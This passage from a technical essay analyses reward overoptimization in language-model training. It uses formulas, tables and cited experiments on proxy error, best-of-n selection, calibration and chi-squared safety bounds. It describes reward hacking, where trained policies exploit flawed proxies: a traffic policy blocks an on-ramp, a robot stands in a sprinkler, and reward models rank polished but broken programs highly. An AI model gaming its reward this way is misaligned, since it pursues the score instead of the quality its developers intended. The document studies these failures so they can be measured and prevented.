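[m + (1 − m) · e^t] / [(1 − f) + f · e^t].

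This is above 1 exactly when f + m is below 1. Since δ = −(f + m) for a checker, the threshold is again a slope of −1.

However, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − m)/f, no matter how small β is. With both error rates at 10%, that limit is 9. If one reference answer in ten is right, training can raise the share of right answers to at most 50%, which is the share among reference answers that pass the checker.

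### Jointly normal quality and error

If V and X are jointly normal, every quantity has a simple formula. Let Var(V) = a, Var(X) = b and Cov(V, X) = c under the reference policy. This is a linear error with δ = c/a. Tilting by exp(tR) shifts the mean of each variable by t times its covariance with R and leaves all variances and covariances unchanged. So

gain in V = t(a + c),

gain in R = t(a + b + 2c),

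KL = t²(a + b + 2c)/2.

The loss from training on R instead of V at the same β is −tc, which is linear in t. If c is positive, the loss is negative, so quality is higher than with a perfect reward.

To compare rewards at the same KL, we solve the last equation for t and substitute it into the first:

gain in V = ρ · (standard deviation of V) · √(2 · KL),

where ρ is the correlation between V and R. This is the formula from the independent case, and the covariance changes only ρ. The table sets a = 1. A perfect reward would gain 2.00 at β = 0.5 and 2.83 at 4 nats.

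| Error | b | c | Corr(V, X) | Gain in V at β = 0.5 | Gain in V at 4 nats | Gain in R at 4 nats | Gain in V per point of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 3.46 | 0.67 |
| Positively related | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.42 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 4.10 | 0.62 |
| Mean-reverting | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.42 | 1.40 | 2.09 | 2.68 | 0.78 |
| Prediction error | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
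| Strongly mean-reverting | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.99 | 0.60 | 2.68 | 0.89 | 3.00 |
| Reversed | 2.25 | −1.2 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.61 | 2.61 | −0.24 |

Only the last reward makes quality worse, although its error is less strongly correlated with quality than the error in the row above. Its error is larger, however. With b = 2.25, the error varies more than quality does, so the slope can fall below −1.

The correlation of −0.99 does little harm at a fixed KL. At a given error variance, the gain falls as c drops from zero to −b, the value for prediction error. It rises again as c drops below −b, because the error then acts more and more like a change of scale, which a smaller β can undo.

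The correlation ρ has the same role in best-of-n. If V and R are jointly normal, selecting by R gives a fraction ρ of the improvement from selecting by V. For Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, this predicts about 27%, fairly close to the 21% the judge achieved.

A policy's distance from the ideal policy is a poor guide to its quality. In *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) prove that in the normal case, the KL divergence between the policy trained on a true reward and the policy trained on an approximate one is half the variance of the error, or t²b/2 in our notation. At β = 0.5, every reward in the table with b = 0.5 therefore gives a policy exactly 1 nat from the ideal policy, yet the gains in V range from 0.60 to 2.60. Sargood and colleagues find the same leading term for weak optimization without assuming normality.

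### Why positive covariance can look good or bad

The positively related error gives the highest gain in V at β = 0.5 but a low gain per point of proxy reward R. Both results occur because good answers tend to receive positive errors, so the reward exaggerates differences in quality. At a fixed β, this makes the policy favor good answers more strongly, but it also means that each point of R represents a smaller difference in quality.

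Suppose developers train until the proxy reward has risen by 2 points. Average V rises by 1.24 at a KL of 0.95 nats if c = +0.3, and by 1.56 at a KL of 2.22 nats if c = −0.3. V rises more when c = −0.3 because the policy has to move further from the reference policy to raise the proxy reward by the same amount.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, make a comparison of this kind. They model optimization as keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold r, and show that in the normal case the average V of those outputs is approximately

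r · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

when r is large. The fraction is the reliability ratio, shown in the last column of the table above. They conclude that negative covariance helps average quality and positive covariance hurts it.

This conclusion comes from comparing rewards at the same threshold, which can be much more selective for one reward than for another. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a threshold of 5 keeps about one output in 3,600 when c = +0.3 and one in 15 million when c = −0.3. If we instead keep the same top share of outputs for each reward, average V is proportional to ρ, so the reward with positive covariance does better (ρ = 0.90 against 0.74).

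The conclusion also depends on Majka and El-Mhamdi's assumption that quality varies more than the error does. If b is larger than a, the fraction rises with c. The assumption also excludes the reversed case, in which a higher threshold lowers average V.

They classify the effects of optimization into four grades, according to what happens to the kept outputs as the threshold rises:

| Grade of Goodhart's law | Correlation between V and R | Average V |
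|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Goes to its minimum |

Under their assumption, the normal case is benign. As r grows, the correlation among the kept outputs is approximately

(a + c) · √(a + b + 2c) / (r · √(ab − c²)),

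which goes to zero whatever the covariance. The reason is that most of the kept rewards lie just above the threshold. Their variance shrinks to zero, while V still varies among outputs with the same reward.

The tilted policy has no cutoff, and its variances and covariances are the same at every t, so the correlation between V and R never changes. By the same definitions, KL-regularized training on these rewards would have no Goodhart effect. A falling correlation among selected outputs is therefore not evidence that further optimization has stopped improving quality.

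### When a rising score guarantees rising quality

The tilted policy gives the same weight to all outputs with the same reward. Training changes how often each level of reward occurs, but not the mix of outputs at that level. Sargood and colleagues call this level-set invariance. It means that

E_t[V] = E_t[κ(R)], where κ(r) = E₀[V given R = r].

The calibration curve κ gives the average quality of reference outputs at each reward. For the three answers in the first section, κ(1) = 1, κ(2) = 2, and κ(3) = 0. At t = 2, averaging κ over the trained policy's rewards gives 1.38, as in the original table.

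As t rises, the policy shifts toward higher rewards. If the calibration curve never falls, average V can't fall either, because its rate of change is Cov_t(κ(R), R), which can't be negative for such a curve. This guarantee holds for any relation between V and X that meets that condition. It also holds for best-of-n and threshold selection, which choose outputs by reward alone. It does not strictly apply to PPO, which might change the mix of outputs that share a reward, for instance if some are easier to learn.

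In the normal case, the curve is a straight line with slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), so it rises exactly when δ is above −1. In general, a rising curve is sufficient to keep average V under the tilted policy from falling, but it isn't necessary. In the earlier example where one output in a billion had an independent error of 1,000, an output with a reward of 5 is excellent, while one with a reward of 1,000 is only average. The curve falls steeply between those two rewards, yet average V never falls.

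### Rewards that equal expected quality

If the reward is the best estimate of quality given some information, R = E₀[V given information], then κ(r) = r. Average V therefore equals average R under the tilted policy at every β, so raising the average reward raises average quality by the same amount. Overoptimization can't occur, even though the error is negatively correlated with quality.

Take the earlier reward model that can't check facts and gives every confident answer a 6, the average quality of such answers. Suppose it gives hesitant answers a 5, which is also their true quality. If training moves 10% of the total probability from hesitant to confident answers, average reward and average quality both rise by 0.1, so the reward doesn't overstate the improvement. However, the policy gets no better at avoiding confident wrong answers.

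We can also say how large the improvement is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in the reward used for training is exactly

β · [KL(πₜ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖πₜ)].

For a calibrated reward, this is also the gain in V, so quality rises by at least β times the usual KL divergence. In the table's prediction-error row, β is 0.25 and both divergences are 4 nats, so the gain is 0.25 × (4 + 4) = 2.00.

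This suggests replacing a miscalibrated reward R with κ(R). Among all policies that reweight reference outputs by their score alone, training on κ(R) gives the best trade-off between average V and the KL penalty, because average V equals average κ(R) for every such policy. If κ rises everywhere, recalibration leaves the ranking and best-of-n unchanged but corrects the sizes of the differences between scores, which affect the tilted policy. If κ falls somewhere, recalibration also changes the ranking.

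Recalibration can't recover information that the score lacks. Sargood and colleagues show that under weak optimization, training on κ(R) gains approximately t times the variance of κ(R), while training on a perfect reward would gain t times the variance of V. The shortfall is t times the average variance in quality among outputs with the same score.

They also consider the aim of making the policy as close as possible to the one trained on V. The best reward for this is (1/t) · log E₀[exp(tV) given R], which slightly favors scores at which quality is more uncertain. At small t, using κ(R) instead adds only a divergence of order t⁴.

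### What calibration requires

The calibration has to hold on each prompt. Suppose confident answers always score 6 but deserve an 8 on half of the prompts and a 4 on the other half, while hesitant answers always score and deserve a 5. The scores are right on average, but training favors confident answers on every prompt, which makes answers worse on the half where confident answers deserve a 4.

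Developers also have to estimate the calibration curve from labeled outputs. Sargood and colleagues fitted combinations of four image scores to predict a stronger reward model's score, then used them to steer an image generator. With 256 labeled images per task instead of 32, prediction error on new images fell from 1.01 to 0.71. But the sampler only approximated the tilted policy, and the better estimates did not improve steering. The average distance between the steered images' reward and its target rose from 1.27 to 2.72, partly because several tasks overshot the target at the steering strengths chosen.

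A more serious difficulty is that the labels usually come from the reference policy, which may rarely produce the outputs that training will favor. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies a model with one good output of quality 0 and several bad ones of quality −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but overrates the bad ones.

Suppose one in a thousand reference outputs is bad and the judge gives each bad output a score of +1. The judge's mean squared error is then only 0.004. If developers label 500 reference outputs, there is a 61% chance that none of them is bad, so the developers would find no error to correct. Without a correction, the policy trained at β = 0.1 would produce a bad output 96% of the time.

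## Why a proxy that correlates with quality can still fail under stronger optimization

In the last example, the judge was almost perfect on the reference policy's outputs, but training failed because it favored bad outputs that the reference policy rarely produces and the judge grossly overrated. Strong enough optimization can also lower quality without such outputs, even when the reward correlates well with quality and has light-tailed errors. This can happen if the spread of the error changes with quality, or if the average error changes nonlinearly with quality.

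### Errors that vary more on poor outputs

Suppose half of the reference policy's outputs are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The judge scores every good output 1, and its scores for bad outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with quality. The reward also looks useful, since it has a correlation of 0.58 with quality and ranks a good output above a bad one 84% of the time.

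A normal error with mean zero and variance σ² adds a factor of exp(t²σ²/2) to an output's weight in the tilted policy. Here only the bad outputs get this factor, so training multiplies the odds of a good output by

exp(t) / exp(t²/2) = exp(t − t²/2).

| t | Average R | Share good, noise on bad outputs only | Share good, independent error | Share good, noise on good outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
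| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 3.95 | 2% | 98% | over 99% |

The second column shows the case where only bad outputs have noise. The reward keeps rising, while quality peaks at t = 1 and is back where it started by t = 2. If only good outputs have noise, training does better than with independent error. The covariance between error and quality is zero in all three cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

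The exponent multiplies quality by t but the variance by t². With only two levels of quality, any extra variance on the bad outputs therefore eventually outweighs their lower quality. A small difference in variance delays the harm. If the error's variance were 1 on bad outputs and 0.9 on good ones, the share of good outputs would reach 99.3% at t = 10 and return to 50% only at t = 20.

Best-of-n has the same weakness. About 8% of reference outputs score above 1, and all of those are bad. The share of good outputs falls from 71% for best-of-3 to 27% for best-of-16 and 7% for best-of-32.

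Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-n. If V is bounded and the error is normal with mean zero, the selected output's average quality approaches the level of V with the largest error variance as n grows. In one simulation, they spread V evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and made the error noisiest on the worst outputs. When reward and quality had a correlation of 0.5, average V peaked at best-of-4 and had fallen by 1.94 at best-of-512, well below random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward's ranking accuracy was 83%, but average V still fell by 0.60 after peaking at best-of-32. At 0.9 and above, V did not decline within 512 samples, although the theorem implies that it would with more.

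This pattern seems plausible for tasks where right answers look alike and wrong ones vary, because some wrong answers will be very convincing.

### Unbiased at every level of quality

Kwa and colleagues used unequal error variance to show that their guarantee requires the error to be independent of quality. They note that intuitively obvious ways to weaken this assumption make the result false. In their example from the first section, quality V is standard normal, and the judge is exact except on middling outputs (V between −1 and 1), where its error has mean zero and standard deviation 2.

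For the tilted policy, average V is 0.46 at t = 1, 0.49 at t = 2 and 0.72 at t = 4. It dips slightly between t = 1 and t = 2, then rises again toward 1, the top of the noisy range. With any independent light-tailed error whose tilted average is finite, average V would be 1, 2 and 4 at the same values of t.

The outcome depends on which outputs the judge scores noisily. If the judge were noisy only on outputs with V between −2 and −1, strong optimization would push average V toward −1, one standard deviation below its starting point. So training can make outputs worse even when the judge's error is unbiased at every level of quality.

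The noise also has to be large in this example because V has no upper limit. If the noise had a smaller standard deviation than V, whose standard deviation is 1, excellent outputs would eventually outweigh the overrated ones and average V would rise without bound.

### A feature that is good only up to a point

Nonlinear errors can arise even when the judge has no noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. A policy trained against it can then write answers longer than any in that data.

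Let L be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference average, and let q be the part of its quality that has nothing to do with length. Both are standard normal and independent. Suppose that

V = q + 0.5L − 0.25L² and R = q + L.

Extra length improves an answer until it is one standard deviation longer than average, and about 84% of reference answers are shorter than that. At two standard deviations the benefit is gone, and beyond that, extra length does harm. Among reference answers, the reward has a correlation of 0.90 with quality, and its error has a covariance of 0.125 with quality.

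Tilting raises the averages of q and L by t each, so

gain in V = 1.5t − 0.25t² and KL = t².

| t | KL (nats) | Gain in R | Gain in V | Cov(V, X) under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 2.25 | −2.125 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 | 0 | −8.875 |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | −4 | −15.875 |

Quality peaks at t = 3, and the entire gain is gone by t = 6. The covariance turns negative earlier, at about t = 0.7, but V keeps rising for a while because the reward still favors higher q.

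The usual checks on the reference policy's outputs would miss this. R is exactly normal, so its tail would look normal too. The calibration curve turns downward only above R = 6, and only about one reference answer in 90,000 scores that high.

The reward in this example weights length at twice its average value among reference answers, but average V would eventually fall even if the weight were correct. If R were q + 0.5L, which matches the slope of V on L among those answers, average V would still peak, though later (t = 10) and at a higher gain (6.25). The decline happens only if extra length eventually lowers V. If very long answers were no better than long ones, but no worse, average V would never fall, because training would still raise q.

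Writing d for the square root of KL, the gain in V is

d · (1.5 − 0.25d).

Other numbers can give the same shape. If an answer's features are jointly normal, the reward is linear in them and quality is quadratic in them, then the gain in V is a multiple of t plus a multiple of t². KL is proportional to t², so the gain is always quadratic in d. It rises and then falls if optimizing the reward raises quality at first but later pushes some feature past its best value.

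*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result in a more general setting. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than an agent with no information about the true reward, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about that reward. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on the starting level if the agent's capability is limited enough.

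### The curves measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of such a rise and fall in language models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. All the language models were from the GPT-3 series.

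With A and B as positive constants that differ between methods and proxies, the gains in gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (A − B · log d)

The best-of-n curve has the same form as the length example, with A = 1.5 and B = 0.25. This form was chosen using samples of up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it held when tested up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly, losing its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

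The quadratic in the length example describes the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, but the reinforcement learning runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, so the quadratic need not match them. PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in scores. Plots of gold score against proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

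In runs with a KL penalty, the proxy score was higher at a given KL than in runs without one, as expected if the penalty brings training closer to the tilted policy. The gold score was not measurably higher, and the penalty only made it level off sooner, much as stopping early would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this finding could be sensitive to training settings.

Larger proxies had smaller values of B, so gold scores declined less under optimization against them. A larger policy did not make overoptimization worse. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

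They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Part of the proxy's gain comes from noise, which reduces A, the initial slope of the gold score. They show that independent normal noise, or sufficiently small bounded noise, could not by itself produce the decline. They expect B to come mostly from extremal Goodhart. They use the term, from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), for cases where a proxy's relation to quality breaks down on outputs unlike those it was trained on. The length example is one such case, though the curve alone can't show whether any feature was responsible, or which one.

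The experiment used a reward model to define true quality, so it also leaves out errors that come from judges' own preferences, such as a taste for confident or agreeable answers. Any such preference would be part of the gold score and would not count as an error.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these data don't determine which shape is right.

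The same paper has evidence that length is a cause of overoptimization. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. But correcting for length during training did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature involved.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training the proxy on more data raised gold scores, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues found one in 2026. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's peak gold gain. For their smallest proxy, with best-of-n, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from the √(log M) fit was not statistically significant. The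 results were similar when they approximated the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

Either way, data has steeply diminishing returns, since increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The theory also suggests how much optimization a dataset can support. If a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt, the KL budget should be about log(pM). With p = 1%, that would be about 8 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 2 nats for 600. The theory gives an upper bound on the gain from M comparisons, but it doesn't explain why quality falls once optimization goes too far.

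KL has proved less reliable as a warning sign across models than the 2022 results with two policy sizes suggested. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a training objective that rewards varied outputs instead of penalizing departure from the reference policy. Policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the reference without immediately collapsing, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized at similar KL values. This could happen because KL measures only how much the policy changes, while the harm depends on which features change, as in the length example.

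Accuracy also declines less often with newer reward models, at least on mathematics. Gui and colleagues used four of them to choose among up to 256 answers to problems from two mathematics datasets. No decline was statistically clear when the reward models received the question and answer together, as they normally would. When one reward model received only the answers, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and then fell by a statistically clear 6 percentage points. The missing question alone did not cause this, because the decline was no longer clear when they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual conversation format.

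### Heavy tails with dependence

None of the examples so far requires heavy-tailed rewards. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, selecting ever higher scores can at worst return average V to its reference value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the errors depend on quality and average V falls to its minimum.

V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the worst possible output has V = 0. With their scale parameter set to 1, the error satisfies

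P(X > x given V = v) = exp(−v · (xᵃ − 1)) for x ≥ 1,

where a larger a means a lighter tail. Averaged over all outputs, P(X > x) is 1/xᵃ, a power law. But the very large errors come almost entirely from outputs with V close to zero. With a = 3, an error above 10 has a probability of about 37% when V = 0.001 and e^(−999) when V = 1.

This reward also appears to track quality on typical outputs, with a correlation of 0.65 under the reference policy for a = 3. The table shows the average V of outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold.

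| Reward threshold | Average V, heavier tail (a = 3) | Average V, lighter tail (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.00002 | 0.00000006 |

Most outputs that score above a moderate threshold are excellent. Above a high threshold, a score is more likely to come from a huge error on a nearly worthless output than from high quality, because true quality V has a lighter tail than the error.

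Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, but this is true only at extreme thresholds. At a threshold of 20, average V is still far higher with the lighter tail, and the order reverses only above about 32. In the limit, the average V of the outputs kept at threshold r is about 1/rᵃ, and the share of outputs kept is also about 1/rᵃ. A lighter tail then gives a lower average V at the same threshold because fewer outputs pass it. If we instead keep the same share of outputs for every a, average V approaches that share as the share shrinks, whatever the value of a.

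The result also depends on outputs with V arbitrarily close to zero. If every output had a V of at least 0.1 and a were above 1, errors would have lighter tails than V, and average V would rise without limit as the threshold rose. Because the reward is heavy-tailed, KL-regularized training has no finite optimum for it at any β, so the table applies only to selection by threshold. The example proves that dependence can make heavy-tailed errors much more harmful, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

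### Does dependence explain the declines?

Open reward models look light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true quality explains why gold scores declined in the 2022 experiment. They suggest that a policy optimized toward large errors may activate reward model features that are undesirable under the true utility. The length example shows that this is possible, since quality falls there even though the reward is exactly normal.

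Two rival explanations are that open reward models have heavy tails that went undetected, or that only OpenAI's reward models have them. The 2022 best-of-n curve can't rule out either explanation, because heavy-tailed independent error can also make quality rise and then fall under best-of-n.

However, independent error can't make best-of-n worse than picking an answer at random, so a worse-than-random result is evidence of dependence. Gui and colleagues found such results in code generation. When Starling-7B-alpha picked the best of 32 programs, its picks were correct 16.5 percentage points less often than random picks. For InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, the drops were 17.1 and 7.6 points. Starling-7B-alpha is also one of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, and its scores looked close to normal on text from a chat model.

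These three reward models ranked programs worse than chance even before strong selection, so they are not cases of a good proxy that later fails. Eurus-7B comes closer, since its ranking accuracy was 54% and the share of correct programs peaked at best-of-2 before falling by 5.9 points at best-of-32. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The share of correct programs among Eurus-7B's four highest-scoring out of 32 was 13.0 points above average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 12.7 points below average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

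The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to parse and to include documentation. Gui and colleagues caution that these differences do not show what caused the high scores. Still, the differences are what we would expect if the reward increased with polish even in programs that don't work.

Error therefore does depend on true quality in some reward models whose scores look light-tailed. For the 2022 curves, this dependence is still an inference, but it is better supported than the two rival explanations. Kwa and colleagues say that more research is needed to understand why outputs with large errors have low utility.

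## Which guarantees survive dependence

When the error depends on true quality in an unknown way, the theorems for independent error no longer apply. Developers may still know the correlation ρ between R and V among the reference policy's outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee from ρ alone, but it requires limiting chi-squared divergence from the reference policy instead of KL.

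They call R a correlated proxy if ρ is positive under the reference policy. The guarantee is against reward hacking, which they define as optimizing R until average V is lower than under the reference policy. Overoptimization can begin well before that. For the three answers in the first section, average V starts to fall at t ≈ 1.15 but doesn't drop below its starting value until just after t = 2.

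This definition excludes unreasonable proxies such as −V, but it still allows R and V to disagree by any amount on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. In the paper's traffic simulator example, average speed is the proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. The trained policy stops a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars behind that car wait indefinitely.

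### From a correlation to a lower bound

Measure V and R in standard deviations from their reference averages, and call the results v and z. The best straight-line prediction of v from z is ρz, so we can write

v = ρz + e,

where the remainder e has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with z. For a trained policy π,

E_π[v] = ρ · E_π[z] + E_π[e].

Developers can measure the gain in reward, G = E_π[z]. They can't measure E_π[e], which may be negative because the remainder e, though uncorrelated with the reward overall, can still be low on the outputs that training favors.

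Let w = π/π₀ be the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. Since e averages zero under the reference policy, E_π[e] equals E₀[(w − 1) · e]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E₀[(w − 1)²] · √(1 − ρ²).

The average E₀[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, written χ². Therefore

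gain in V ≥ ρG − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²),

with both gains in standard deviations.

A limit on KL can't replace the limit on χ² here. Suppose ρ is 0.87, so the remainder e has a variance of about 0.25. Then e could be −5,000 on one output in 100 million and almost zero elsewhere. A policy that produces that output 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats, but e lowers its average quality by 50 standard deviations. Its χ² divergence is 10,000, which is large enough for the bound to allow for this loss.

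### Two sharper versions

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues is

gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) · [G − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The proof uses the same inequality with the roles of z and v reversed. It bounds the remainder left after predicting z from v, then solves for the gain in V.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, looked for the worst case directly. Among all true utilities that have correlation ρ with the reward, they found the one under which a given policy does worst. The result is

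gain in V ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

The extra G² appears when we split w − 1 into a part linear in R and a remainder. The linear part accounts for exactly G² of the chi-squared divergence, and it can't shift e because e is uncorrelated with R. No better bound is possible from ρ alone, since for any given policy some V attains this one.

For the three answers in the first section, ρ is 0.68. The table converts the bounds back to points of V.

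| t | KL | χ² | Simple bound | Theorem 5.1 | 2026 bound | Actual gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.0 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 11.8 | −0.62 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

The 2026 bound equals the actual gain here because there are just three answers. Only two sets of utilities for them have the right average, spread and correlation with R, and the real set is the worse of the two.

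Theorem 5.1 and the 2026 bound are positive for exactly the same policies, those with G² > (1 − ρ²) · χ². So developers can't optimize any further under the 2026 bound before losing the guarantee against reward hacking, but the gain it guarantees up to that point is larger.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose R is normal under the reference policy. For the tilted policy, G² is then twice the KL divergence, and χ² is exp(2 · KL) − 1. The guarantee holds as long as

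2 · KL > (1 − ρ²) · [exp(2 · KL) − 1].

The right-hand side grows exponentially, so the guarantee ends at some KL for every ρ below 1.

| Correlation ρ | KL at which the guarantee ends | Largest guaranteed gain in V | KL at that gain | Gain at that KL if V and R are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
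| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

If the error were independent of true quality, V, average V would not fall at any KL divergence. If we know only that the correlation is 0.9, we can rule out reward hacking only up to a KL divergence of 1.4 nats.

In the worst case at that limit, which is not especially strange, V depends on R alone. V rises with R until R is 1.8 standard deviations above average, then falls, and it drops below its average once R passes 2.8 standard deviations. Only about 3% of reference outputs lie beyond the first threshold, and 0.3% beyond the second. The earlier example of a reward model that overvalues length also has a correlation of 0.90 and fails in a similar way, but its gain in V disappears only at 36 nats.

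For the same correlation, best-of-n allows more optimization than a tilted policy. When ties are rare, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows only in proportion to n. The table compares best-of-n with a tilted policy at the same KL, again for normal rewards.

| n | KL | ρ needed for best-of-n | ρ needed for the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
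| 4 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with the labels. If its scores were normally distributed, that correlation would guarantee that best-of-2 does no harm, but it would not guarantee the same for best-of-4.

Best-of-n does better because its weights are closer to a linear function of the reward. If w is exactly linear in R, reweighting can't shift the remainder at all, and ρ determines the gain in V exactly. A chi-squared penalty produces such weights. Maximizing average R − β · χ² for one prompt gives

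w = 1 + (R − E₀[R]) / (2β),

provided that no reward is more than 2β below the average. (Otherwise the policy drops the lowest-scoring outputs, and the weights are linear only above a cutoff.) The gain in V is then Cov₀(V, R)/(2β). Under a KL penalty, the corresponding formula is only an approximation for weak optimization. Here it is exact, however V and X are related.

### What no such bound can promise

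Theorem 5.1 gives a condition under which a policy is safe, but developers may not be able to find a policy that meets it. For any ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would raise both R and V, but the bound is at most zero for every policy.

For ρ = 0.5, the construction has two prompts. Two thirds of the time, the policy receives a prompt with two equally likely answers, a good one (V = 1, R = 1) and a bad one (V = −1, R = 0). Otherwise it receives a prompt with only one possible answer (V = 0, R = −1). Always choosing the good answer raises average V by 0.67, but Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that average V falls by no more than 0.49.

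The difficulty comes from pooling the prompts. Reward and quality agree perfectly on the only prompt where the policy can change the answer, but the other prompt makes the pooled correlation low. Applying the theorem to each prompt separately removes the problem, because for a single prompt with finitely many answers and a positive ρ, a small enough linear reweighting always has a positive bound. This is another reason to measure the correlation within prompts.

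The other impossibility result, Theorem A.5, concerns policies that take many actions in sequence. It shows that no penalty based on how much the policy's choice of action changes in each situation, including KL and chi-squared penalties, can guarantee that raising the penalized reward won't lower the true reward. This is because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

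Theorem 5.1 avoids this problem by comparing the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. For a chat model that writes one answer per prompt, this is the same as comparing distributions over answers. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Testing chi-squared penalties

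Laidlaw and colleagues tested both divergences in five environments, including the traffic and insulin simulators. The insulin proxy weighted the cost of the drug above the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the lockdown level, and the proxy left out political costs. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

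The fifth environment was RLHF. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true quality. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
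|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
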